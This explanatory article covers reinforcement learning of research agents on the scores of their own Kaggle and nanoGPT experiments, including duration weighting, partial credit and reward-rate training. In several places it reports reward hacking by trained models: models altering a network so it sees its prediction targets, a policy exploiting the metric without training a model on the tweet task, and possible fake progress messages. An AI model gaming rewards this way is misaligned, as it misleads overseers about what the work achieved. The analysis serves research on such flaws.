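# Reinforcement learning of research agents on the results of their own experiments

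## How an experiment's result becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the outcomes of its actions and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to research agents, which are language models that write and run machine learning experiments. The model writes the code for an experiment, and a computer runs it and measures the result. That result might be a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data or the running time of a GPU program. The training procedure then uses a number based on this result, called an outcome reward, to update the model's weights.

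Most published studies train small open-weight models. The laboratories that build the largest models publish little about how they train them, so it is uncertain how far the published findings apply to those models. Even for small models, it is often unclear how much of a gain comes from the trained weights, whether a higher score reflects a finding that holds elsewhere, and whether the agent has become better at choosing experiments or only at getting them to run.

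### The precedent in architecture search

The idea predates language-model agents. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small recurrent network, the controller, to design image classifiers by choosing the height, width and number of filters in each layer. They trained each classifier for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images outside its training data. The controller's reward was the cube of that accuracy. They trained 12,800 designs in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points below the previous best network of a similar kind. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the modern wave of interest to this work and reports that it took two weeks on the 800 GPUs.

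The controller chose from a short list of options (filter heights of 1, 3, 5 or 7, for instance), and Zoph and Le added rules that patched incompatible layers together so that the designs would run. A language model that writes free-form Python lacks these safeguards and can propose almost anything, and much of what a small model proposes crashes.

### One rollout, from prompt to update

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) describe a loop of this kind in detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They train Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters. The model being trained is called the policy, which means it is treated as a probability distribution over what it writes next. One of their tasks comes from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. The task is to predict who received a free pizza after asking strangers for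 one online, based on the posts they wrote.

The prompt lists the data files, the available software packages, the metric and where the script must save its predictions. It also includes a sample post, in which someone who has run out of money offers a level-48 game account in exchange. The policy must answer with a plan of three to five sentences and one block of code, in at most 1,024 tokens. A typical script turns each post's text into word-frequency features, fits a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) to posts with known outcomes, and writes a probability of success for each test post.

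A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then runs the script. If the script writes a valid file, a grader compares the predictions with the true outcomes and returns the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One script the agent wrote after training added the requester's account history, tuned the forest's settings, ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66. A script that fails gets a reward of −10, plus 0.1 for each milestone it passed, such as loading the data.

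A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to scored result. The training procedure collects a batch of 128 rollouts and computes an advantage for each, which is how far its score is above or below a baseline. It then changes the model's weights to make the text of above-baseline rollouts more probable and the text of below-baseline rollouts less probable. The changed model generates the next batch. Yang and colleagues continued until the reward stopped improving, which took one to three days per task on eight A100 GPUs.

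### The policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

The update follows the policy gradient. For an agent that writes its whole answer in one go, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the text the policy wrote, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that text under the policy with weights $\theta$, $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and $J$ is the expected reward. Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes the text more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the move. For an agent that acts in several steps, the expression inside the brackets becomes a sum over the steps.

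The formula suits experiments because it contains no derivative of the score, and nobody can differentiate through a script that opens a file and fits a random forest. But the expectation is over the policy's own samples, so the policy can learn only from things it already sometimes writes. Yang and colleagues therefore had to use only 12 competitions in which the untrained model produced a valid solution within 128 tries.

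Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient less noisy and, if the baseline does not depend on the action, leaves it correct on average. Zoph and Le used a moving average of earlier accuracies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Yang and colleagues adapted, uses a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. PPO also limits how far each batch can move the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on the same batch, which tends to ruin a policy if its changes are not limited. Their method computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the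 best result got 1, the method averaged 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it.

For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and at every token it has to estimate a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to remove the critic. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original mathematics experiments. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the output receives this advantage. The objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

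GRPO saves the memory that a critic would occupy but often uses far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That trade is good when a sample is a short mathematical answer, but less obviously so when each sample is a training run on a GPU. Zhang, Geng and colleagues also warn in their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), that advantages estimated from a group can be noisy. Still, by mid-2026 GRPO was "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

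Suppose GRPO draws four pizza scripts, with rewards on the scale above. Two crash immediately and earn −10, and the others score 0.60 and 0.66. The advantages are then −1.00, −1.00, +0.99 and +1.01, so the update mostly teaches the policy not to crash and barely favors the better method over the worse one. Now suppose all four scripts run and score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. The scripts scoring 0.60 and 0.66 now get advantages of −1.34 and +1.34, so the update strongly favors the better method. With a heavy penalty for failure, early training therefore mostly teaches the policy to write code that works. Later training can teach it which methods are better only if it still proposes different ones. It may not, because training can narrow its proposals to a few that reliably earn reward (diversity collapse).

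### Execution and judgment

That calculation mixes two abilities, execution and judgment. Execution is turning a chosen idea into code that runs and yields a valid result. Judgment is deciding, before the result is known, which idea or experiment is worth running.

Suppose an agent's scripts crash half the time and otherwise score 0.60. If a crash counts as zero, the agent averages 0.30. Two copies of the agent are then trained separately. Agent A keeps the same methods but crashes only 40% of the time, which raises its average to 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. Agent B still crashes half the time but switches to a method that scores 0.72, which raises its average to 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. Their average rewards are the same, although Agent A improved in execution and Agent B in judgment.

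In this toy case, reporting the crash rate would be enough to distinguish better execution from a change in the choice of methods. Real cases are harder to interpret. An agent may crash less because it has switched to simpler methods, which is a change in choice. Or the average score of its working scripts may rise because it can now implement a difficult method it had been proposing all along, which is a change in execution.

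The reward also doesn't distinguish between good and bad choices within a single rollout. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, the tokens that chose a random forest and the tokens that spelled the file path correctly receive the same advantage. Averaging over many rollouts partly helps, since choices that tend to go with high scores receive more positive updates, but only when the rollouts differ in those choices. The problem is harder for agents that make long chains of tool calls, and Zhang and colleagues regard assigning credit to individual steps as largely unsolved. *DeepSeekMath* also covers an alternative, process supervision, in which a separate model scores each step of the reasoning. For research, this shifts the problem to the scoring model, which would need to identify a promising experiment before its result came in.

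*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that proposing good ideas and implementing them are separate abilities. In its system, one model call writes an idea in ordinary language and another turns it into code. Claude-4.5-Sonnet proposed ideas for improving a GRPO training recipe. When it also implemented them, 84% ran through to a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the figures were 90% and 78%. The ideas were the same in each comparison, but an average that counted failures as zero could have made the GRPO ideas look half as good when GPT-5 implemented them.

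### Changing the weights and searching with a frozen model

An agent can get better results without training. Every agent runs inside a scaffold, a fixed program that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and search. AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, keeps a tree of earlier scripts and repeatedly prompts the model to improve on them, without changing the model's weights.

The scaffold can have a large effect on an agent's score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds on the same 75 Kaggle competitions. It reached medal level in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, although the share of valid submissions varied only between 44% and 55%. AIDE did better partly because it kept prompting for improvements for up to 24 hours, while runs in the other two scaffolds tended to end early, sometimes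 within minutes. The search budget, meaning the attempts or the time and compute allowed before reporting the best result, also matters. OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when only the best of eight attempts had to succeed. The second figure is a best-of-n result, based on the highest score among n attempts, and is not comparable with an average.

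Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search with frozen models, which put ideas that had beaten the baseline back into the prompt and had the models generate new variants. Within ten rounds, it cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Such a search stores its progress in an archive of past attempts and leaves the model unchanged, whereas a weight update changes what the model writes even when the prompt contains no past attempts. Researchers can also put a trained policy inside a search scaffold, but then it is hard to tell how much of a good result came from the training and how much from the search.

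Some policies are trained on a single task and others on many. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model for each of the 12 competitions and left a single agent for many tasks to future work. A copy trained on only one competition can improve by converging on scripts that suit that dataset, and in this respect it resembles a search that stores its archive in the model's weights. A policy trained on many tasks can be tested more rigorously, on a held-out task for which it received no reward during training.

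### The test beds

MLE-bench, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues at OpenAI, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions covering text, images, signals and other data. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU. A local grader ranks its submission on the original human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's thresholds. Bronze requires finishing in the top 10% in a competition with a thousand teams or more, or the top 40% if there were fewer than 250. The main metric is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

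The comparison with humans is approximate. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so Chan and colleagues built many of the test sets from public training data. The agents also have newer tools than many of the human entrants had. The best result at the launch in October 2024 was o1-preview's 16.9%. Later systems have scored much higher. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 43.56% on all 75 competitions, and *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven selected competitions, with one run on each.

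MLE-bench provides no training tasks. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) supplies them in a collection of more than 200 Kaggle competitions, 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The agent can request information about the task, run code, read the resulting errors and scores, look up its own history and try again. Each competition has its own container, with limits on time and memory and with directories that the agent cannot open. The collection includes 68 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Because the evaluation split holds only 50, a model trained on the training split has probably practised on some of MLE-bench, and its MLE-bench score may not be a held-out result.

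In KernelBench, the model receives ordinary PyTorch code and has to write a faster GPU program, or kernel, that computes the same thing. The benchmark first checks that the kernel is correct, then scores it by its measured speedup.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's loss on validation text falls to 3.28, which is about as uncertain as choosing the next token from 27 equally likely ones. By December 2025 the best human entry took under 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues adapted the contest for automated research by fixing the training time at 25 minutes, so that no run would take vastly longer than another, and using the reciprocal of the final loss as the reward. They also had to lock the evaluation code because, during development, models had several times changed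 the network in ways that let the network see the tokens it was supposed to predict. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

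## A small model trained on Kaggle scores, and its drift toward fast scripts

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B on the pizza task with an ordinary distributed training framework, and the model's scripts ran faster as training went on. By the end, the model had settled on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which finished in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest scored 0.65 but took longer.

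The loss here was only 0.01, but the same cause can affect tasks other than pizza requests. Machine learning experiments can take from a second to several days, and ordinary asynchronous training favors the short ones whether or not they are better. Yang and colleagues changed the update to correct for this and gave partial credit to scripts that fail. They report that, with both changes, the small model outscored much larger frozen models on most of their 12 Kaggle competitions.

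### Why fast scripts get more updates

The framework runs many scripts in parallel and updates the model before all of them finish, because waiting for the slowest would leave machines idle. Slow scripts may also hit a time limit and return nothing. Fast scripts are therefore overrepresented in the training data.

Suppose the policy writes script $x$ with probability $\pi(x \mid s)$, and the script takes time $\Delta t_x$ to run. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of completed runs of $x$ in a training period of length $T$ as

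$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}$$

The policy-gradient updates from these runs add up to a total push of

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}\, \hat{A}_x\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$$

The bias comes from the running time in the denominator. If two scripts are equally probable and equally good, but one runs ten times faster, the faster one gets ten times the push. Multiplying each update by the script's running time cancels the denominator:

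$$G'_x = \pi(x \mid s)\, T\, \hat{A}_x\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$$

The push now depends on the script's probability and advantage, as in the ordinary policy gradient. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each running time by the batch average so that one very slow script does not cause a very large update.

Suppose the policy writes a fast script and a slow script almost half the time each. The fast one takes 1 minute and scores 0.60, and the slow one takes 10 minutes and scores 0.68. About once in 180 attempts, the policy writes a third script, which crashes and earns −10. These crashes lower the average reward to 0.58, so the fast script has an advantage of 0.02 and the slow one has an advantage of 0.10.

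In 100 minutes, the formula gives 50 completed runs of the fast script and 5 of the slow one. Without weighting, the total push is 50 × 0.02 = 1 for the fast script and 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 for the slow one, so the worse script gets twice the push. With duration weighting, the totals are 50 × 1 × 0.02 = 1 and 5 × 10 × 0.10 = 5, a ratio of 1 to 5, which matches the ratio of the advantages.

If this example had no crashing script, the average reward would be 0.64 and the fast script would have a negative advantage, so its many samples would push its probability down. The bias toward fast scripts therefore does the most harm while failures still keep the baseline below the reward of every working script.

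The correction is exact only if a script's chance of entering the training data is inversely proportional to its running time. Yang and colleagues assume this in their proof, but in their pseudocode the trainer launches $m$ times as many scripts as one batch needs and updates the model when a full batch has finished. Suppose $m$ is 2, half of the scripts take 1 minute and the other half take 10. The batch then fills up with fast scripts, and weighting cannot make up for the missing slow ones. If $m$ is 1, every script finishes and there is no bias to correct, so the weighting would tilt the updates toward slow scripts. The paper's training settings don't include a value for $m$, so it is hard to know how closely the correction fits the reported runs.

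Across Yang and colleagues' experiments, duration weighting made the best scripts 3.85% better on average. On the pizza task, the unweighted policy settled on a fast script that scored 0.62, while the weighted policy found a slower one that scored 0.67. The average running time still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good scripts generally being fast. Duration weighting only removes a sampling bias, whereas *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) penalizes the agent for the time it uses.

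### Partial credit for scripts that fail

Most of a small model's first scripts fail. A grader that checks only the submission file cannot distinguish a script that crashed on its first line from one that trained a good classifier but saved the predictions in the wrong folder. If both earn −10, the policy does not learn which was closer to working.

Yang and colleagues therefore give partial credit through what they call environment instrumentation. Before each script runs, a frozen copy of the original Qwen2.5-3B inserts up to seven print statements to mark when the script has imported its packages, loaded the data, defined a model, computed a training loss, trained the model, computed a test loss and predicted the test labels. Each statement must come after the step it marks. A simple text search of the script's output then adds 0.1 to the floor of −10 for each message it finds, so a failed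 script can receive at most −9.3. A valid script receives the grader's score, which is usually between −1 and 1.

If the policy inserted the print statements itself, training would reward it for printing "trained model" whether or not it had trained one, as Yang and colleagues point out in the September 2025 preprint. A frozen copy inserts them instead, and because it receives no reward, training cannot teach it to cheat. The policy could still happen to write scripts that print the right phrases, and the text search would count them. This would do limited damage, because a full set of fake messages earns only −9.3, far less than a typical working script.

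The scale can also give a valid submission a lower reward than a script that crashes immediately. For metrics where lower is better, the reward is the score with its sign flipped. In a competition to predict which chatbot answer a user will prefer, untrained Qwen in the AIDE scaffold had a log loss of 11.48. A valid submission with that loss would earn −11.48.

Partial credit helped much more than duration weighting. Yang and colleagues report that partial credit improved the best scripts by 22.06% over ordinary PPO. Without it, some training runs never produced a valid submission, including one on diagnosing plant diseases from photographs. Partial credit was meant to get scripts to run, but a policy whose scripts run more often also gets more evidence about which methods work.

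### The tweet task and the missing model

In another competition, each tweet comes with a sentiment label, and the task is to extract the phrase that supports it. The metric is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In one training run, the policy settled on a script that used no machine learning. The script computed the Jaccard similarity between each word of a test tweet and the whole tweet, then returned the word with the highest score.

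Yang and colleagues describe this as exploiting the evaluation metric, but the code they print does so very badly. Every single word from a tweet has the same similarity to the whole tweet, one divided by the number of distinct words in it. Python's `max` function returns the first of any tied items, so the script always picks the first word of the tweet.

The policy is prompted to train a model, but the reward does not enforce this. Chan and colleagues forbid agents on MLE-bench from writing predictions directly from their own knowledge, and provide a tool that uses GPT-4o to search an agent's logs for violations. But the grader that supplied the reward reads only the submission file, and the training loop Yang and colleagues describe does not check the logs.

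In the preprint, Yang and colleagues trace the shortcut to the difficulty of loading training data. A small model often fails at that step, so a script that opens only the test file is a safer way to get a valid score. Partial credit, which only failed scripts receive, should help by rewarding them for getting as far as loading data and training a model. But a script that writes a valid file without training a model still gets the grader's score, with no penalty for skipping training.

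### Results on the 12 competitions

The table shows each system's average score over three runs. The trained policy's score in each run is the best score among 128 scripts it wrote after training. The other columns show frozen models in AIDE, with 24 hours per competition except where marked. "None" means no valid submission.

| Competition | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, 100 hours | Trained Qwen2.5-3B |
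|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | | | |
| Insults in comments | 0.870 | none | none | none | 0.895 |
| Essay grading | 0.331 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Pizza requests | 0.589 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Phrases in tweets | 0.027 | none | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, May 2022 | 0.787 | 0.939 | 0.743 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
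| Patent phrase matching | 0.065 | none | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |
| Plant disease photographs | 0.628 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| *Lower is better* | | | | | |
| Leaf species | 0.884 | 6.747 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Transparent conductors | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.059 |
| Authors of horror stories | 0.596 | 0.487 | 0.701 | 0.546 | 0.404 |
| Chatbot preferences | 11.48 | 1.269 | 2.211 | 1.451 | 1.081 |

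Yang and colleagues say the trained model is best on 8 of the 12 tasks, but it is best on 7 by the averages in their table. It beats the 100-hour GPT-4o runs on 8. It also beats its own untrained version in AIDE on all 12, sometimes by a wide margin.

The paper also reports an average improvement of 22% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging the relative changes in the table gives the same figure if the change on the insults task, where Claude has no score, is counted as zero. The average combines changes that are hard to compare, such as a 72% fall in log loss on leaf species and a 6% rise in ranking accuracy on pizza requests. Some of the improvement also reflects unreliable runs by Claude. On the December 2021 task, Claude averaged 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. GPT-4o with 100 hours averaged 0.957 on the same task, slightly above the trained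 model.

A win over the frozen models can mean little, as the chatbot task shows. Entrants in the competition predict the probabilities of three outcomes: the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie. Giving each a probability of one third yields a log loss of ln 3, or about 1.099. All the frozen models did worse than that, and the trained model did only slightly better, at 1.081.

Improvement prompts, a third part of the method, also contributed to these scores. In half of the training prompts, Yang and colleagues showed the policy one of its earlier scripts with the script's output and asked for a better one. At test time they generated some scripts from scratch and others by improving earlier ones, then kept the better result. This raised scores by 8% on average over always starting from scratch, but most of that came from leaf species, where the log loss fell from 0.469 to 0.124.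 The average gain over the other 11 tasks was about 2%. Without the improvement prompts, the trained model would have scored worse than Claude on leaf species and no better than guessing on chatbot preferences.

The scripts are competent and conventional. For essay grading, one of the better ones turned each essay into word frequencies and fitted gradient-boosted decision trees, which took 281 seconds and scored 0.73. Its plan included a transformer from `timm`, a library of image models, but the code did not use one. Similarly, the plan for the 115-second pizza script specified Bayesian optimization, but the code ran a grid search. The reward depends only on what the code achieves, so the update reinforces the words of the plan whether or not the code follows them, which makes the plans poor evidence of the policy's judgment.

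### The same grader for training and testing

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues state that the reward is performance on the test split. The same grader then scores the 128 final scripts, and they report the best score. The test labels therefore influenced the result twice, first through the rewards for thousands of scripts during training and then through the choice of the best final script.

The frozen models had neither advantage. Chan and colleagues let agents check as often as they liked whether a submission was valid, but did not reveal its score, so AIDE had to pick its final submission without seeing test scores.

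The policy never sees the test labels, but over many updates it can move toward settings that happen to suit those test rows, such as a certain tree depth or random seed. Picking the best of 128 scripts also favors scripts that score well on those rows by luck. The size of the effect is unknown. Computing rewards on half of the test rows and reporting scores on the other half would be one way to measure it, but neither version of the paper describes such a split.

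In the version published at ICLR 2026, Yang and colleagues write "held-out data" instead of "test split", but the same grader still provides both the reward and the final score, and the main results are unchanged. The data is held out only in the sense that the scripts cannot read its labels.

The new version does add a useful check on the number of final samples. With 64, 128 or 256 scripts, the best score hardly changes on the three tasks tested. With only 8, it drops from 0.663 to 0.621 on pizza requests, below Claude's 0.627, and from 0.895 to 0.862 on insults, below the 0.870 of untrained Qwen in AIDE. At least on these two tasks, the advantage depends on drawing many scripts and knowing which one scored best. Yang and colleagues reply that AIDE also produces many scripts, with averages between 277 and 681 on four tasks when they raised its limit to 1,000. That is a fair answer about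 the amount of search, but it does not address the fact that AIDE chooses among its scripts without test scores.

Other evidence also suggests that the weights improved. The average score of all 128 scripts, not just the best ones, rose during training on every task and with five different random seeds. But an invalid script counts as −10 in this average, so much of the rise could come from scripts that stopped failing. Yang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of changing the weights. On the pizza task, they sampled many scripts and fine-tuned the model to imitate the better ones. The score was 0.60 before fine-tuning and 0.59 or 0.62 afterwards, depending on how strictly they filtered the scripts, with error margins of about 0.1. Reinforcement learning reached 0.66.

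The choice of tasks narrows the claim further, because untrained Qwen could already produce valid submissions for all 12. Yang and colleagues say they wanted to study improvement in machine learning engineering, not basic instruction following. That is reasonable, but the results cannot show how the method would do on MLE-bench's other 63 competitions.

The amount of compute also differs. Training took 192 to 576 GPU-hours per competition on A100s, while the frozen models that Chan and colleagues tested had one A10, a weaker GPU, for 24 hours, plus the compute needed to run the model itself. In the final abstract, Yang and colleagues limit the claim to a small model "when given enough compute" and to "a given MLE task", which is closer to what they tested.

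### A reproduction on the pizza task

A student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course repeated the experiment on pizza requests, with some changes. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the model specialized for programming, fine-tuned it on examples before reinforcement learning, and replaced PPO with GRPO. The reward was nearly the same.

The base model produced 2 valid submissions in 128 attempts. After 100 updates, all 128 scripts in the final training batch were valid, as were all 16 in a separate validation batch.

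The scores improved much less. The policy converged on a word-frequency and logistic-regression template much like the one in the original drift. It finished at 0.629, compared with 0.57 for Qwen in AIDE and the 0.66 that Yang and colleagues reported. After training, scripts kept receiving the same score, which left GRPO with no training signal.

The project also tested replay, which puts earlier successful scripts back into later training batches. Replaying every valid script lowered the policy's final score to 0.567, because some of those scripts predicted the same probability for every request and scored exactly 0.5. Replaying only scripts that scored above 0.5 brought the final score back to about 0.63, but no variant clearly exceeded that.

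This is a course project on a single task, and it is an imperfect test of the original because it changed the model and algorithm. But it separates execution from the score more clearly than the original's averages do, and almost all of the improvement it found was in execution.

The project also found that training slowed down as the model produced more working scripts. In a run with a different small model, from Microsoft's Phi family, the share of valid submissions rose from 3.1% to 91.4%, and the average running time rose from 2.66 to 64.33 seconds. A working script takes longer to test because it has to train its classifier before it can be scored, while a script that crashes on loading the data takes almost no time.

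## Charging the agent for the time its experiments take

Yang and colleagues weighted updates by running time so that fast scripts would not dominate training, but their reward does not depend on how long a script takes. A script that scores 0.001 more counts as better even if it runs ten times as long. An engineer with limited computing time might prefer the faster script, because the time saved could go to other experiments. Tian and Yang's method, Reward-rate Policy Gradient (RPG), accounts for the time a script takes in the reward.

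### A price for each minute

RPG tries to maximize the reward rate, which is the policy's long-run reward per unit of time:

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a script and $\delta$ is the time it takes to run. A policy gradient needs a number for each rollout, not a ratio of two averages, so RPG trains on the relative reward:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \rho\,\delta$$

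The rate $\rho$ is now the amount of reward the agent loses per unit of time. If $\rho$ equals the best reward rate that any policy can achieve, written $\rho^*$, then maximizing the average relative reward also maximizes the reward rate. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) restates this standard result for reinforcement learning. It holds because no policy has a reward rate above $\rho^*$, so the average relative reward cannot be above zero, and only a policy with the best rate reaches zero.

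Suppose one script scores 0.64 in 1 minute and another scores 0.70 in 10 minutes. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, the fast script has a relative reward of 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62 and the slow one has 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so training favors the fast one. With a penalty of 0.005 per minute, the relative rewards are 0.635 and 0.650, so training favors the slow one. The two tie at about 0.0067 per minute, where the penalty for the nine extra minutes equals the 0.06 gain in score.

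Preferring the fast script is efficient if the agent could spend the nine minutes it saves on other experiments that gain more than 0.0067 per minute. But if quick scripts have stopped raising the score, a high penalty per minute keeps the agent from trying slower work that still could. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, a ten-minute script would have to score 0.82 to match the fast one.

Tian and Yang include a similar choice in a simulation. A slow option earns 1.80 in 2 units of time and a fast one earns 1.00 in 1 unit, so the fast option has the better rate. But the learner also faces other situations in which every option earns less, and these bring the best overall rate below 0.8. The slow option is the better choice whenever the charge per unit of time is below 0.8. At a charge of 0.5, for instance, its relative reward is 0.80, against 0.50 for the fast option.

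### Estimating the price from past attempts

The best rate is unknown at the start because it belongs to the policy that training is supposed to find. Dinkelbach iteration, a method from the 1960s for maximizing ratios, starts with a low estimate of the best rate, finds the option with the highest relative reward under that estimate, uses that option's actual rate as the next estimate, and repeats.

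As long as the price is below the best rate, at least one option earns more than its time costs. The chosen option therefore has a rate above the current price, and the price rises to that rate. It cannot rise past the best rate, because each new price is the rate of some option. With a finite number of options, the process must end at the best one.

For the two scripts above, the slow script is the better choice at a price of zero, so its rate of 0.07 per minute becomes the next price. At that price the fast script has a relative reward of 0.57 and the slow one has zero, so the price rises to the fast script's rate, 0.64, and the process stops. If these two scripts are all the agent can do, the fast one is clearly better, and prices as low as 0.02 or 0.005 make sense only if the agent also has less rewarding work to do. At 0.64 per minute, the charge for a script that ran for more than 94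 seconds would exceed even a perfect score of 1.

The fast script does so well partly because it earns its full score every time it runs. Ten runs in ten minutes earn 6.4, but submitting the same predictions to a Kaggle competition ten times still gives a score of 0.64. If the reward were instead the improvement over an earlier score of 0.635, the fast script would earn 0.005 per minute and the slow one 0.0065. Tian and Yang add a bonus of 0.5 when a script beats every script in the archive of past attempts, but they leave it out of the price estimate and the archive's ranking.

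A deadline is another way to make time matter. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains agents by rewarding them for finishing within a time limit and for using the time available. This reward does not penalize a slow experiment that fits within the limit.

RPG cannot compare every possible script, so it estimates the charge per unit of time from past attempts. The model works on a batch of 128 chains, each a series of attempts to improve earlier scripts. Tian and Yang fit a probability distribution to the chains' accumulated rewards and times, giving older evidence less weight. They then draw 1,000 simulated batches from the distribution, divide each batch's total reward by its total time, and use the 95th percentile as the charge. The high percentile moves the estimate toward the reward rate of the policy's better work.

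Tian and Yang prove that small errors in this estimate keep the price within a band around the best rate, but the band can be very wide because its width depends on the ratio of the longest running time to the shortest. If scripts take between 1 and 600 seconds, an error of only 0.17% lets the lower end of the band fall to zero. This is a worst case, and the method did better in simulations where the best rate was known. Across 30,000 choices, it lost about as much reward as an older method, or less, without searching through every policy.

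### Scripts that fail fast

Charging for time gives the policy an incentive to write scripts that crash. If a failed script earns zero, its relative reward is $-\rho\,\delta$, which is highest when the script fails immediately. A working script can easily score lower. With $\rho = 0.64$ per minute, the ten-minute script in the example has a relative reward of −5.70, while a script that crashes on its first line has a relative reward of almost zero.

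Tian and Yang therefore charge every failed script for the full time limit, however early it failed, and add a penalty of −10. The limit is 10 minutes for most tasks and 20 minutes for four others. With a time charge of 0.02 per minute and a 10-minute limit, every failure gets −10 − 0.20 = −10.20, while a valid submission that scores zero after nearly ten minutes gets about −0.20. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any valid submission beats any failure by at least 10, whatever the time charge.

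But the repair treats a long experiment that runs out of time the same as a script that crashes immediately. Tian and Yang give no partial credit for the steps a failed script completed, so the policy has little reason to risk a slow method. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for using tools early in training may similarly teach other agents to avoid tools altogether.

The repair also does not cover scripts that work but do nothing useful. Tian and Yang use the competition's metric directly as the reward for 15 of their 22 tasks. On pizza requests, the metric is the area under the ROC curve, so a script that gives every request the same probability scores 0.5. If it ran in one second, its reward would be 30 per minute, far above the 0.64 of the fast script in the example. This is less of a problem for the other seven tasks, because their reward is the submission's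 percentile on the human leaderboard, where a guess usually ranks low.

### Results on Kaggle competitions

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 competitions from MLE-bench. For each competition, they trained it three times with RPG and three times with ordinary reinforcement learning on the score alone. Each script had two CPUs and 16 GB of memory. The short time limits and modest hardware ruled out most ambitious work even without the time penalty.

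RPG scored 19.2% better on average after Tian and Yang dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. They compared the average score of the model's chains within a fixed running time. This measure is reasonable for someone who needs a steady supply of decent scripts, but less so for a Kaggle entrant, who needs only one good script.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose every chain from one system scores 0.64, while half the chains from another score 0.50 and half score 0.75. The first system has the higher average, 0.64 against 0.625, but the second has found the better script. Chan and colleagues judge an attempt by whether its final submission earns a medal, and a higher average does not necessarily produce more medals. The measure also favors RPG by design, since ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward saving time.

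Tian and Yang illustrate the difference with a competition to identify which of three authors wrote an excerpt from a horror story. After ordinary training, the model combined several kinds of text features and fitted 1,200 gradient-boosted trees, which took 13 seconds and gave a log loss of 0.727 (lower is better). After RPG training, it used word counts and logistic regression, which took 5 seconds and gave a log loss of 0.469.

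This makes the example a poor illustration of a trade-off between time and quality. A policy rewarded only for its score should also prefer the script with the log loss of 0.469, so charging for time cannot by itself explain why ordinary training produced the worse script. Charging for time may steer a small model away from complicated scripts that it writes badly, but one pair of scripts is not enough to show this.

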